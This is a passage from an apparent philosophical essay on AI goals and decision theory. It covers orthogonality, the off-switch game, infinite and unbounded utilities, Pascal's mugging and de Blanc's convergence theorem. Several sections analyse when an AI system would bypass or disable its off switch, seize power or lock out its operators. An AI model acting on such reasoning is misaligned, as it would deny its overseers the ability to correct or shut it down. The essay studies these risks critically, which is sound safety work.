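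Dung's main reply concerns amoralists, people who understand morality well in theory but are completely unmoved by it. A professor of ethics, for example, might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that her statements about what she ought to do are not genuine moral judgements, because they don't motivate her. A machine could likewise announce that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting."

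Other critics of orthogonality argue that intelligence and values develop together. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so it is unrealistic to separate intelligence from values completely. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) argues that its results with language models challenge the thesis, because they suggest that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that language models have considerable moral understanding, which makes them less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

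Defenders of the thesis distinguish understanding from motivation. Dung grants that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone else, but says it might still not care about them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar distinction between intelligence, the ability to optimise for a given goal, and wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing.

I think the defenders are right that an agent need not care about values it has not been given, but the critics may well be right that such agents are unlikely. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so it wouldn't be surprising if they picked up human values along with human knowledge. This tells us much less about systems built in other ways. Dung himself leaves open whether designers could use any reward function at all to train a system to handle a wide range of real-world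 tasks. If they couldn't, some combinations of ability and goals would be impossible to build in practice.

Even if the critics are right, Lučiūnas's conclusion does not follow. They expect an intelligent agent to acquire common sense or moral values, whereas he expects it to pursue power endlessly. If a superintelligence discovered and followed objective values, its designers would no longer choose its goals, but it would presumably also discover whether seizing power from everyone else is wrong.

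### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about goals can also make a machine easier to control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what she wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off has a utility of 0.

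*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking therefore has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob should ask.

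Rob should ask even if it is fairly confident. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, there is a 90 per cent chance that Alice wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a rational human, who approves an action exactly when it is good for her. If U is the action's utility to her, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is the smaller of two quantities:

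- the probability that U is positive × the average of U when it is positive
- the probability that U is negative × the average size of the loss when it is negative

In the first hotel example these are 18 and 8, so the advantage is 8. In the second they are 40.5 and 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

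Lučiūnas's agent and Rob are both unsure what they should ultimately pursue, but Rob lets Alice decide whether to switch it off, while Lučiūnas's agent gathers power. They act differently because they are unsure about different things. Rob wants to satisfy Alice's preferences, so her decision to switch it off is evidence that its plan was bad. Lučiūnas's agent is looking for a value that perhaps nobody knows, so it can't learn what that value is from Alice's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never does better by waiting if it regards the off switch as a random event, like a lightning strike. Designers can influence which kind of uncertainty a system has, and that choice is part of specifying its values.

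The guarantee depends on several conditions, including Alice's reliability. Suppose Rob sometimes mishears yes as no and no as yes. With values from −40 to 60, asking remains the better option until the error rate reaches about 31 per cent. With values from −10 to 90, an error rate of just over 1.2 per cent is enough to make Rob book without asking. A more confident machine will stop asking at a lower error rate.

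If Rob is certain what Alice wants, it gains nothing by asking, and loses something if she might answer wrongly. Sometimes people would want a machine not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine that is wrongly certain will ignore a sensible adult for the same reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Designers can't make it as uncertain as possible, though, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless.

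Asking must also cause Alice little or no inconvenience. In the second hotel example, Rob would stop asking if her lost time or annoyance came to more than 0.5. Neth adds that a machine might not value learning at all. The usual proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the standard rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites work by Carey as showing that an agent with the wrong initial beliefs about people's values or rationality can go on resisting correction.

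Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, find that a machine can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human if it knows something she doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that is equally likely to be written for version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant can see which. The human's computer is equally likely to run either version, and only she knows which. These are the payoffs from running the code.

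| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code. The assistant is perfectly aligned, since it has exactly the same goals as the human, but under this better policy she loses the chance to stop it in half of all cases.

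Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that comes closest to Lučiūnas's worry. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might disable its off switch, learn about its objective, and only then decide whether to act. A machine that expected to work out people's true preferences by itself could therefore have a reason to prevent them from switching it off in the meantime.

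## What infinite payoffs do to expected utility

If the timetable system does assign some outcome infinite utility and a positive probability, then according to step 3, actions that might lead to that outcome outrank all actions with only finite stakes. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager. Most critics of the wager have attacked its premises while conceding that its conclusion follows from them. Hájek (2003) argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that the conclusion doesn't follow, and his argument applies equally to step 3.

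### Every act has infinite expected utility

Imagine that someone lets a fair coin decide. If it lands heads she wagers for God, and if it lands tails she doesn't. The expected utility of this plan is

(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞,

which is exactly as high as the expected utility of wagering outright. She could roll a die instead and wager only on a six, since a sixth of infinity is still infinity. She could wager only if her lottery ticket wins. Hájek even lets the wager depend on whether a meteor passes through a mountain by quantum tunnelling. These plans are mixed strategies, which leave the choice between acts to chance. The wager tells her to maximise expected utility, and all of these plans do so.

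She doesn't need a coin or a die either. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might still end up wagering for God one day, and so might a devil worshipper. If q is the probability that an act leads to wagering for God, and p is the probability that God exists, the act's expected utility includes q × p × ∞, which is infinite whenever q and p are positive. Regularity guarantees a positive q for every act, but Hájek points out that ordinary uncertainty about one's own future is enough. Every act therefore has the same infinite expected utility, so expected utility theory gives no reason to choose one over another.

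A defender of the wager might object that if the coin lands tails, the gambler should wager anyway, as if it had landed heads. Hájek replies that her expected utility is still infinite whatever she does next. He adds that a good strategy needn't have the best result, just as fire insurance is sensible even for a house that never burns down.

The timetable system is in the same position. It could seize a data centre to search for the infinite-utility outcome, or it could run the trains. But a punctual train might carry a physicist to a meeting where she works out how to achieve that outcome. Even a minute chance multiplied by infinity is infinite, so running the trains has infinite expected utility too. So does cancelling them, since she might work it out at home instead.

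Step 3 is therefore only vacuously true. Actions that might lead to the outcome outrank actions with only finite stakes, but no action has only finite stakes. Lučiūnas can't dismiss the physicist as too far-fetched, because under step 2 a rational agent must give every possibility a positive probability.

The usual format for numbers in computers includes a value for infinity, and a millionth of that value is still infinity. A program that gets infinity for both of two options will choose between them by its tie-breaking rule, perhaps taking the first on the list, even if that option is seizing the data centre. Such a system would be useless and possibly dangerous. But the calculation doesn't support Lučiūnas's claim that rationality pushes every such system towards power, because it favours neither option.

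### Rival infinities and undefined sums

Pascal considered only one God. Diderot pointed out that there might be others, and the many-gods objection now has a large literature. Hájek mentions several variations. William James thought God might not reward people who believe only for the sake of the prize. A forgiving God might reward everybody, and a God who has already chosen whom to save might ignore the wager.

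An AI system would also face rival possibilities of this kind, such as an infinite reward for machines that let people switch them off. Lučiūnas could reasonably say that this is less likely than an infinite reward for gathering power. But as long as the system multiplies each probability by plain infinity, the difference in probability doesn't matter, and obeying the off switch scores as highly as disabling it.

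Infinite harms cause a worse problem. Suppose an action has a 99 per cent chance of an infinitely good result and a 1 per cent chance of an infinitely bad one. Its expected utility is

(0.99 × ∞) + (0.01 × −∞) = ∞ − ∞,

and this sum has no value. It is tempting to say that the good result should win because it is so much likelier, but infinity has already absorbed the 0.99 and the 0.01. Simply declaring that ∞ − ∞ is zero doesn't help. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, subtracting infinity from both sides would then give 1 = 0. Computers mark the result of this subtraction as "not a number", and a test of whether it is larger or smaller than something else always comes out false. If every action has some chance of each result, then no action has a defined expected utility. The options don't tie in this case, because there is nothing to compare.

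In *on infinite ethics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor recommends a remedy from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. On this view, infinity makes sense only as the limit of a finite process, and paradoxes arise when people take the limit without specifying the process. Suppose the good result is worth a finite number N, and let N grow. If the bad result is worth −N, the action's expected utility is 0.98N, which grows without limit. If the bad result is worth −99N, the expected utility is always zero. If the bad result is worth −N², the expected utility turns negative once N passes 99 and then falls without limit. Calling the results "infinitely good" and "infinitely bad" doesn't specify which of these cases the agent is in.

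### The continuity axiom

These troubles share a source in the foundations of expected utility theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few postulates will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, with a finite utility for every outcome. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* uses an equivalent set of three postulates.

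The ordering postulate requires the agent's preferences to rank all gambles consistently. Independence requires that if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a chance of p to the same chance of q, when the rest of the gamble stays the same. Continuity is the axiom that the gamble on salvation violated. In Lehmann's version, if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, there must be probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

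αp + (1 − α)r > q > βp + (1 − β)r,

where ">" means that the agent prefers what stands on the left. In other words, a good enough chance of the best option beats the middle one, and a poor enough chance loses to it.

Lehmann illustrates this with a patient who will die within weeks unless she has surgery, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her on the table. Continuity implies that she should refuse the surgery if its chance of success is low enough. A patient who would accept it at any chance above zero violates the second half of the condition, and an infinite utility for the long life would explain her choice.

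A plain infinity also violates independence. An agent that prefers a dollar to nothing should prefer "half a chance of the infinite outcome, otherwise a dollar" to "half a chance of the infinite outcome, otherwise nothing". Both gambles have infinite expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between them.

Lehmann argues that nobody could call the patient irrational outright, which seems fair. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply to her, so an agent with infinite utilities needs a different rule.

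### Repairs that restore domination

The most obvious rule, from the philosopher George Schlesinger, is to break ties by choosing the act most likely to win the prize. Hájek and Jackson discuss a choice between a 0.9 chance and a 0.1 chance of infinite utility, where indifference seems absurd. They argue that if probability matters when the stakes are finite, it should matter even more when the stakes are infinite.

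To see how this and similar rules work, suppose the timetable system has two options. Running the trains has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the infinite-utility outcome, and its ordinary benefits add 100 to expected utility. Seeking power has a two-in-a-million chance, and its ordinary benefits add only 10.

| Rule | Run the trains | Seek power | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain infinity | ∞ | ∞ | Tie |
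| Higher probability of the infinite good | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | Seek power |
| Lexical ranking | (0.000001, 100) | (0.000002, 10) | Seek power |
| Surreal numbers | 0.000001ω + 100 | 0.000002ω + 10 | Seek power |
| Relative utilities | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | Seek power |

A lexical ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Hájek's version has two kinds of value, heavenly and earthly, and any increase in the heavenly kind outweighs any amount of the earthly kind. Punctuality would affect the timetable system's choice only between options with exactly the same chance of the infinite outcome.

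John Conway's surreal numbers include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Each surreal number is defined by two sets of numbers already built, one below it and one above it. The infinite number ω has 0, 1, 2 and so on below it and nothing above it, so it exceeds them all. Arithmetic on ω gives other numbers, such as ω − 1, ω/2 and the infinitesimal 1/ω. Unlike plain infinity, ω gets smaller when multiplied by a probability below 1, so a sixth of ω is less than half of ω. In the table, seeking power is ahead by 0.000001ω − 90, which is still infinite.

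In his 2007 paper *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, the philosopher Paul Bartha uses relative utilities, which compare two outcomes relative to a third, the baseline. If the baseline is an ordinary day and the infinite outcome has a relative utility of 1, any finite benefit has a relative utility of 0. A gamble on the infinite outcome then has a relative utility equal to its probability of success.

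The best case for step 3 is that all these repairs restore the domination the argument needs. A rational agent would presumably not accept a theory that ranks all acts equally, and the natural replacements all require the timetable system to sacrifice any number of punctual trains for an extra one-in-a-million chance of the infinite payoff. Hájek accepts that repairs of this kind make the wager valid.

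Hájek's remaining objection to these repairs is theological. Pascal thought salvation was the best possible thing and that nothing could improve it. Plain infinity fits this view, since ∞ + 1 = ∞. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is infinitely greater. And a lexical ranking with two kinds of value could always have a third kind that outweighs both. Hájek says Pascal needs a reward that nothing can increase but that still loses value when its probability falls, and he sees no prospect of one. Lučiūnas's argument only requires an outcome that outweighs the trains, even if something else would outweigh that outcome, so the repairs are much less of a problem for him than for Pascal.

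Allowing ever-larger infinite utilities has a drawback, though. An agent that considers outcomes worth ω, ω², ω³ and so on may have no highest level of value at which to start its comparison. Rules for choosing between two kinds of value don't cover choices among endlessly many.

The repairs also change what step 3 recommends. With plain infinity, Lučiūnas could say that any chance was enough. Under the repaired rules, the agent needs the best chance available, so it has to compare probabilities. It might conclude that a long-lasting, cooperative civilisation is more likely to reach the infinite outcome than a machine that fights its operators and may lose, which would give it a good reason to keep the trains running. Rival infinities also matter again. Suppose a bid for power has a three-in-a-million chance of gaining ω and a two-in-a-million chance of losing ω, while running the trains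 has a two-in-a-million chance of gaining ω and no chance of losing it. Running the trains is then better by 0.000001ω, apart from any finite difference. Lučiūnas can still argue that power helps with most searches, but that is an empirical claim that step 3 can't establish.

Under some repairs, an infinitesimal probability can cancel an infinite utility, so that it no longer outweighs every finite one. If the chances in the table were 1/ω and 2/ω, the trains would win by 101 to 12. Hájek shows that this solution is unreliable, because an agent might choose an infinitesimal that isn't small enough. For example, 1/√ω multiplied by ω is √ω, which is still infinite. Infinitesimal probabilities don't help with a lexical ranking, because even an infinitesimal gain in the higher kind of value outweighs any amount of the lower kind.

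Under Lehmann's variant, a timetable system wouldn't use punctuality even to break ties. An agent that follows his rule ignores any difference that is infinitesimal compared with the amounts involved. If two options have the same chance of the infinite outcome, 100 extra punctual trains add only an infinitesimal proportion to the total, so the agent is indifferent. Lehmann compares this to someone who buys a lottery ticket thinking of the holiday and doesn't care whether there is a consolation prize.

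Leaving ties aside, an agent that follows Schlesinger's rule makes the same choices as one that assigns utility 1 to the infinite outcome and 0 to everything else. The infinite value therefore explains little of the agent's behavior, which comes from caring about one outcome above all others. Such an agent will sacrifice everything else for that outcome, but the repaired mathematics doesn't require a rational agent to have these preferences, and designers can try to build one with different preferences.

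The same comparison shows why designers shouldn't trust finite numbers too much. One of Hájek's repairs scores an endless life by its long-run average, so an eternity at 1 unit a day scores 1. A thousand years of perfect train service followed by nothing scores 0, because the average includes the endless empty stretch that follows. Both scores are finite, yet the endless life still dominates completely. Some reinforcement learning methods also aim to maximize long-run average reward. Hájek also shows that a large enough finite prize can replace the infinite one. In the table, any prize worth more than 90 million would make seeking power the better choice.

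### Infinite worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Infinite Ethics* (2011) starts from a different possibility, that the world already contains infinite value whatever anyone does. Cosmologists take seriously the idea that space is infinite, and an infinite space could well contain infinitely many inhabited planets. A moral theory that adds up the value of every life would then have to count an infinite amount of good, and probably an infinite amount of bad too. Saving a child from drowning adds only a finite amount, so the total stays infinite or, if there is infinite bad as well, undefined. Bostrom calls this threat infinitarian paralysis.

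Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that if the universe contains infinite value, this theory and several like it seem to imply that no available option is better than any other. Hájek's gambler reaches a similar result because each of her acts might win an infinite prize. In Bostrom's case, the problem doesn't depend on anyone winning such a prize, so it would remain even for an agent certain that its own influence was finite.

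A sensible response is to count only the difference that an act makes. Saving the child makes a finite difference that is clearly good. But an agent may be unable to rule out that some other act would affect infinitely many lives, and that small chance would then outweigh the child. Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem. A theory that gives infinite goods priority ranks any chance of an infinite good, however small, above any guaranteed finite good. (Fanaticism in the earlier sense concerns finite payoffs.) An agent that escapes paralysis this way again faces the domination in step 3. Bostrom considers many other remedies and finds serious problems with them too.

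Some of the difficulty comes from principles that conflict when populations are infinite. Suppose two worlds contain the same people, one for every integer. In world A, everyone with a positive number is happy and everyone else is miserable. World B is the same except that person 0 is happy too. The Pareto principle holds that a world is better if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, so B is better than A. Anonymity holds that it makes no moral difference which person has which life. But B has the same lives as A, shifted by one person. Person 0 in B is as happy as person 1 in A, person −1 in B is as miserable as person 0 in A, and so on. Anonymity therefore implies that the two worlds are equally good. In a finite population the principles never conflict like this, because making one person happy changes how many happy people there are.

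Another approach is to measure the average welfare in a region and let the region grow. If nine in every ten people are happy everywhere, the average is high. But because there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, the same people could be rearranged so that only one in ten is happy in every neighbourhood. The average would then fall, and the measure would rank the world as much worse, even though everyone is exactly as well off as before.

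In *On infinite ethics*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) concludes from impossibility results that some otherwise plausible principles must be given up. He also argues that being willing to be fanatical about infinities doesn't help much, because the hard problem is how to value different infinite outcomes and gambles among them. The proposals he surveys often give no guidance on a great many choices. This is also a problem for the repairs, which all treat the infinite good as something the agent can recognise and seek. An agent willing to give up everything for infinite value would still need to know which of two infinite worlds is better.

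This means that "maximise the welfare of everyone, everywhere" is an incomplete instruction for a machine. If the universe may be infinite, the designers have to decide which principle to give up. Otherwise, the choice may depend on an accident of the code, such as the order in which the program adds up lives. The designers could also leave some pairs of worlds unranked, but they would then have to specify what the system does when it faces such a pair, such as asking its operators or carrying on as before.

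The results concern rankings that cover infinite worlds and treat everyone in them impartially, so they don't show that every value specification fails. The timetable system has no such ranking. Its utility depends only on the trains in tomorrow's timetable, so worlds A and B are equally good by its standard if the trains run equally well in both. That would be a ridiculous moral theory, but the system doesn't need a moral theory to schedule trains. The problem is much more serious for people who want a machine to act on a complete moral theory.

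### Infinite penalties

Designers might also introduce infinity deliberately, to make a machine safe. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI system that earns a reward at each time step and can either accept human control or seize power. If it accepts control, people may shut it down at any step. If it seizes power, it incurs a one-time penalty and can no longer be shut down. Saklakov represents an aligned system as one for which this penalty is infinite, or at least greater than anything it could gain, and proves that such a system never seizes power.

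The proof is sound, but it doesn't require infinity. In one of Saklakov's examples, the system values each future step at 99 per cent of the step before, and there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that people shut it down. Accepting control is worth about 50.25 steps' reward, and seizing power is worth 99 minus the penalty, so a penalty of 49 is enough to deter the system. An infinite penalty also works in this model, but only because it applies to a single act that the system can be sure to avoid.

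Real systems rarely have that certainty. Suppose the designers of the timetable system forbid it to cause a death by writing a penalty of minus infinity into its utility function. Trains occasionally kill people, but if the system cancels all the trains, more people will drive, and some may die on the roads. The table below uses invented figures to compare the infinite penalty with a finite penalty of 100 million.

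| Option | Chance of a death | Benefit | Expected utility, infinite penalty | Expected utility, finite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run trains normally | 1 in 10 million | 100 | −∞ | 90 |
| Run trains slowly | 1 in 100 million | 60 | −∞ | 59 |
| Cancel all trains | 1 in 1 million | 0 | −∞ | −100 |
| Crash a train on purpose | 1 | 0 | −∞ | −100,000,000 |

The infinite penalty makes every option equally bad, because every option carries some chance of causing a death. It is meant to make causing a death the worst thing the system could do, but it leaves the system with no reason to prefer a normal day's service to a deliberate crash. This is Hájek's objection with the sign reversed. He later suggested a version of the wager in which damnation has a utility of minus infinity, so that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager risks an infinite loss. That makes tossing the coin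 worse than wagering outright only if wagering outright removes every chance of damnation. An infinite penalty is useful only when at least one option carries none of the risk.

The designers could repair the calculation by telling the system to minimise the probability of a death before considering anything else. It would then run the trains slowly. But it would also take control of every road and signal in the country if it found that this would halve the remaining risk, however much freedom or convenience people lost. Restoring normal service would raise the chance of a death tenfold, so the system would have a reason to lock out operators who wanted to do so. A penalty meant to keep the system safe would therefore produce the behaviour that step 4 predicts.

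The finite penalty gives sensible answers in this table, but it requires the designers to choose an exchange rate between deaths and delays. With a penalty of 100 million, the system accepts an extra risk of nine in 100 million for 40 units of benefit. Many people find it distasteful to put a number on this trade-off, but railways already make it whenever they decide how much to spend on a safety measure.

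Designers who want an absolute prohibition can apply it to commands instead of results. A program could reject any command to open the doors of a moving train before it calculates any utilities, so no option would need an infinite score. But the prohibition would cover only the commands its designers had listed, and the system could still cause the same harm in a way they had not foreseen.

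## What the theorems on unbounded utility show

Designers gain little by banning infinite utilities if they allow finite ones of any size. Even when every outcome has a finite utility, a system with an unbounded utility function may have expected utilities that are infinite or undefined. Several theorems describe when this happens.

### The St Petersburg game

The oldest example is a coin game from the early 18th century. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, she wins a prize with a utility of 2ⁿ. The expected utility of playing is

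(½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows past every finite number. Yet she wins only 2 half the time, and her chance of winning 1,024 or more is 1 in 512. If she maximises expected utility, she should give up any finite good for one play, although she is certain to win only a finite prize.

The game's expected utility is finite if her utility has an upper limit. Suppose no prize can be worth more than 2²⁰, or about a million. The first 20 terms still add 1 each, and all the longer runs together add 1 more, so the game is worth 21. Raising the limit to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, makes it worth 41.

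In the usual version the prizes are sums of money, and a player who cares less about each extra dollar may reasonably pay very little to play. But if her utility function has no upper limit, the problem returns with some other series of prizes that doubles in utility at each step. Suppose the engineers rewrite the timetable system so that it counts every punctual train it ever runs, instead of only tomorrow's. A game that pays out 2, 4, 8 or more extra punctual trains then has infinite expected utility for the system, and so does any option that leaves it a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing.

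### Pascal's mugging

An agent can run into the same trouble without anyone offering it a game. In a 2007 post now on LessWrong, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. In Nick Bostrom's later version, the mugger instead promises a reward and says his powers are "strictly finite".

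Whether the story is too unlikely to matter depends on how the agent assigns probabilities. Yudkowsky had in mind Ray Solomonoff's method, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior probability for every extra bit in the program's length. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. A story with enormous stakes can still avoid a large penalty, because a short program can name a very large number. The table shows how complex the mugger's story would have to be for its improbability to cancel the stakes.

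| Lives at stake | Bits of complexity needed to cancel them |
|---|---|
| A quintillion (10¹⁸) | 60 |
| A googol (10¹⁰⁰) | 332 |
| A googolplex (10 to the power of a googol) | about 3.3 googols |

A full description of the mugger, his powers and his home universe might well take more than 332 bits, so an agent can dismiss the first two offers. It can't dismiss the third this way, because the description would have to take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, while a program that computes a googolplex fits on one line. Yudkowsky's own numbers are much larger. He writes 3↑3 for 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 for 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all.

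Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where he complained that people had begun to use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes. He thinks the real difficulty is that an agent's possible utilities can grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and then the expected-utility sum over all hypotheses does not converge. Predictions don't have this problem, because no hypothesis can give an event a probability above 1. He doesn't think the difficulty arises with stakes the size of the visible universe, or with Bostrom's mugger, who offers a quintillion happy days, since he would give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in a quintillion.

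*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a short unfinished note, turns this into a calculation about a family of programs, one for each whole number m. Each program reproduces everything the agent has observed and then simulates a long, happy life m↑↑↑m times. The programs differ only in m, which takes about log₂ m bits to write, so each has a prior probability of a constant divided by m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, the first three contributions to expected utility are the same constant times 1, 2 and one third of 3↑↑↑3. The constant is tiny because each program has to contain a lifetime of observations, but the third contribution is still enormous, and later ones are even larger.

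It is less clear what an agent in this position would do. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the mugger might kill the people even if he got the money, or spare them even if he didn't, so the possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to cancel almost exactly, since even a tiny difference in probability is vast when multiplied by 3↑↑↑3. He seems to be right, but the difference may not favour paying the mugger. Five dollars spent on mosquito nets might save a child who grows up to discover other universes and rescue everyone in them, and the mugger has given no reason to think this is less likely than his own story.

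### Penalising vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the probability an agent assigns to controlling many lives should fall in proportion to the number of lives. In a universe of N people, very few can each be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest. An agent who doesn't know which of the N people it is should therefore give itself a chance of roughly 1/N of being one of those few. The expected number of lives at stake is then about 1/N times N, or one, however large N is. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

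People can still believe that they matter under the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived can determine whether it does. The penalty gives this a prior probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and human eyes take in roughly a million bits a second.

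In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger says that a googolplex of lives are at stake and tears open the sky to show his powers. The victim answers that the prior odds against the mugger's claim are a googolplex to one. No experience that could fit into a human brain would outweigh those odds, because hallucination would always be more likely. Later, a physicist shows him simple equations that perfectly explain years of telescope data. The victim rejects them because they imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and his prior doesn't let him believe that anyone alive today has so much influence. An AI system with such a prior might reject a correct theory of physics because of what the theory implied about the system's own importance.

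Yudkowsky found a partial solution. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, and the expected benefit of paying rises from one life to a billion lives. The victim should therefore pay, even though he is still almost certain that the mugger is lying. His decision depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise, which seems sensible, though Yudkowsky was uneasy about acting on a claim that one thinks is almost certainly false.

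A leverage penalty alone also fails to make the total finite. If the probability of saving N lives is 1/N for every N, each possibility adds one life to the expected total, which grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity. A hypothesis that takes k bits to describe then contributes about 2⁻ᵏ, and these contributions add up to a finite number. He offered this as his best idea for a prior that an AI system could use, and called the problem wide open.

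The penalty applies to influence over many people, so it misses some other cases. A mugger could threaten to keep his victim alive and in pain for 3↑↑↑3 years, which involves only one person. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises a related worry about hypotheses in which vast numbers of beings can suffer but can't act. These beings would add to the stakes, but the agent could never have mistaken itself for one of them.

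A more basic objection is that beliefs are supposed to describe the world, so a designer shouldn't adjust them just to make a sum converge. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends the adjustment as the most promising way to explain why people may refuse the mugger, but concedes that an agent with such a prior could still take some long-shot gambles.

### De Blanc's theorem

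The mugging involves one hypothesis, but Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a general result about agents that consider every computable hypothesis. At each step in his model, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a perception that depends on all the actions so far. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action based on the history up to that point. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it judges a policy by its average utility across all the environments it considers.

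De Blanc makes one assumption about the agent's beliefs and one about its utility function.

The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. There must also be a program that takes the description of any such environment and calculates a positive number no greater than its probability. Solomonoff's method of halving the probability for each extra bit satisfies this condition.

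The agent's utility depends only on its endless sequence of perceptions and is "computably unbounded": a program can sometimes calculate, from a finite stretch of perceptions, a guaranteed minimum for the total utility whatever comes afterwards, and these minimums have no upper limit. For example, the timetable system's utility might equal the number of punctual trains stated in a report at the end of the year. Once the report arrives, the utility is settled, and the report can contain any number.

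The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities can shrink.

1. There is a search program that takes any target number and finds a stretch of perceptions guaranteeing at least that much utility. For the timetable system, it only has to write the target into the report.
2. List all computer programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring those that never finish. No computable function stays ahead of B. Suppose one did, and call it f. Adding some constant c would then put f(n) + c above B(n) for every n. But a standard theorem about computation guarantees a program that can use its own position in the list, m, and output f(m) + c. B(m) is at least as large as this output, so B(m) would be larger than itself.
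3. For each program in the list that finishes, there is an environment that runs it, gives its output to the search program as a target, and shows the agent the resulting perceptions. The environment also fits everything the agent has seen so far, so past evidence can't exclude it.
4. The condition on the agent's beliefs provides a computable limit on how quickly the probabilities of these environments can shrink. B overtakes that limit infinitely often. Each time, an environment's utility is at least 1 divided by its probability, so it contributes at least 1 to expected utility.

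A sum can converge to a finite value only if its terms shrink towards zero, but infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum are at least 1. The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If the agent's utility is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined for every policy.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this result. One is to let the agent's utility depend on something besides its perceptions. He says that assuming it depends only on perceptions is perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, since it is like assuming that people care only about their perceptions of their families. The theorem would not apply to a system that valued trains instead of reports about trains, though its expected utilities might still fail to converge for similar reasons.

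The utility function could also be one that no program can compute. In De Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, yet every policy has a finite expected utility, but the approach has little practical appeal. Third, the agent could consider fewer environments. The timetable system could consider only worlds where no railway runs more than a billion trains a year, but if that assumption were wrong, the system might be unable to learn this.

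The fourth way out, which de Blanc says may be the simplest, is to bound the utility function. If utilities stay between −100 and 100, each environment adds or subtracts at most 100 times its probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so expected utility also stays between −100 and 100. A bound might still distort what people care about.

### The 2007 version and a failed counterexample

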